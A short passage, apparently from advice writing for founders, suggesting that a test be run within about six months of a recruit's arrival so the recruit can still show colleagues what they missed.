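The founder should run the first of these tests within about six months of a recruit's arrival. If colleagues fail it, the recruit will probably still be there to show them what they missed.
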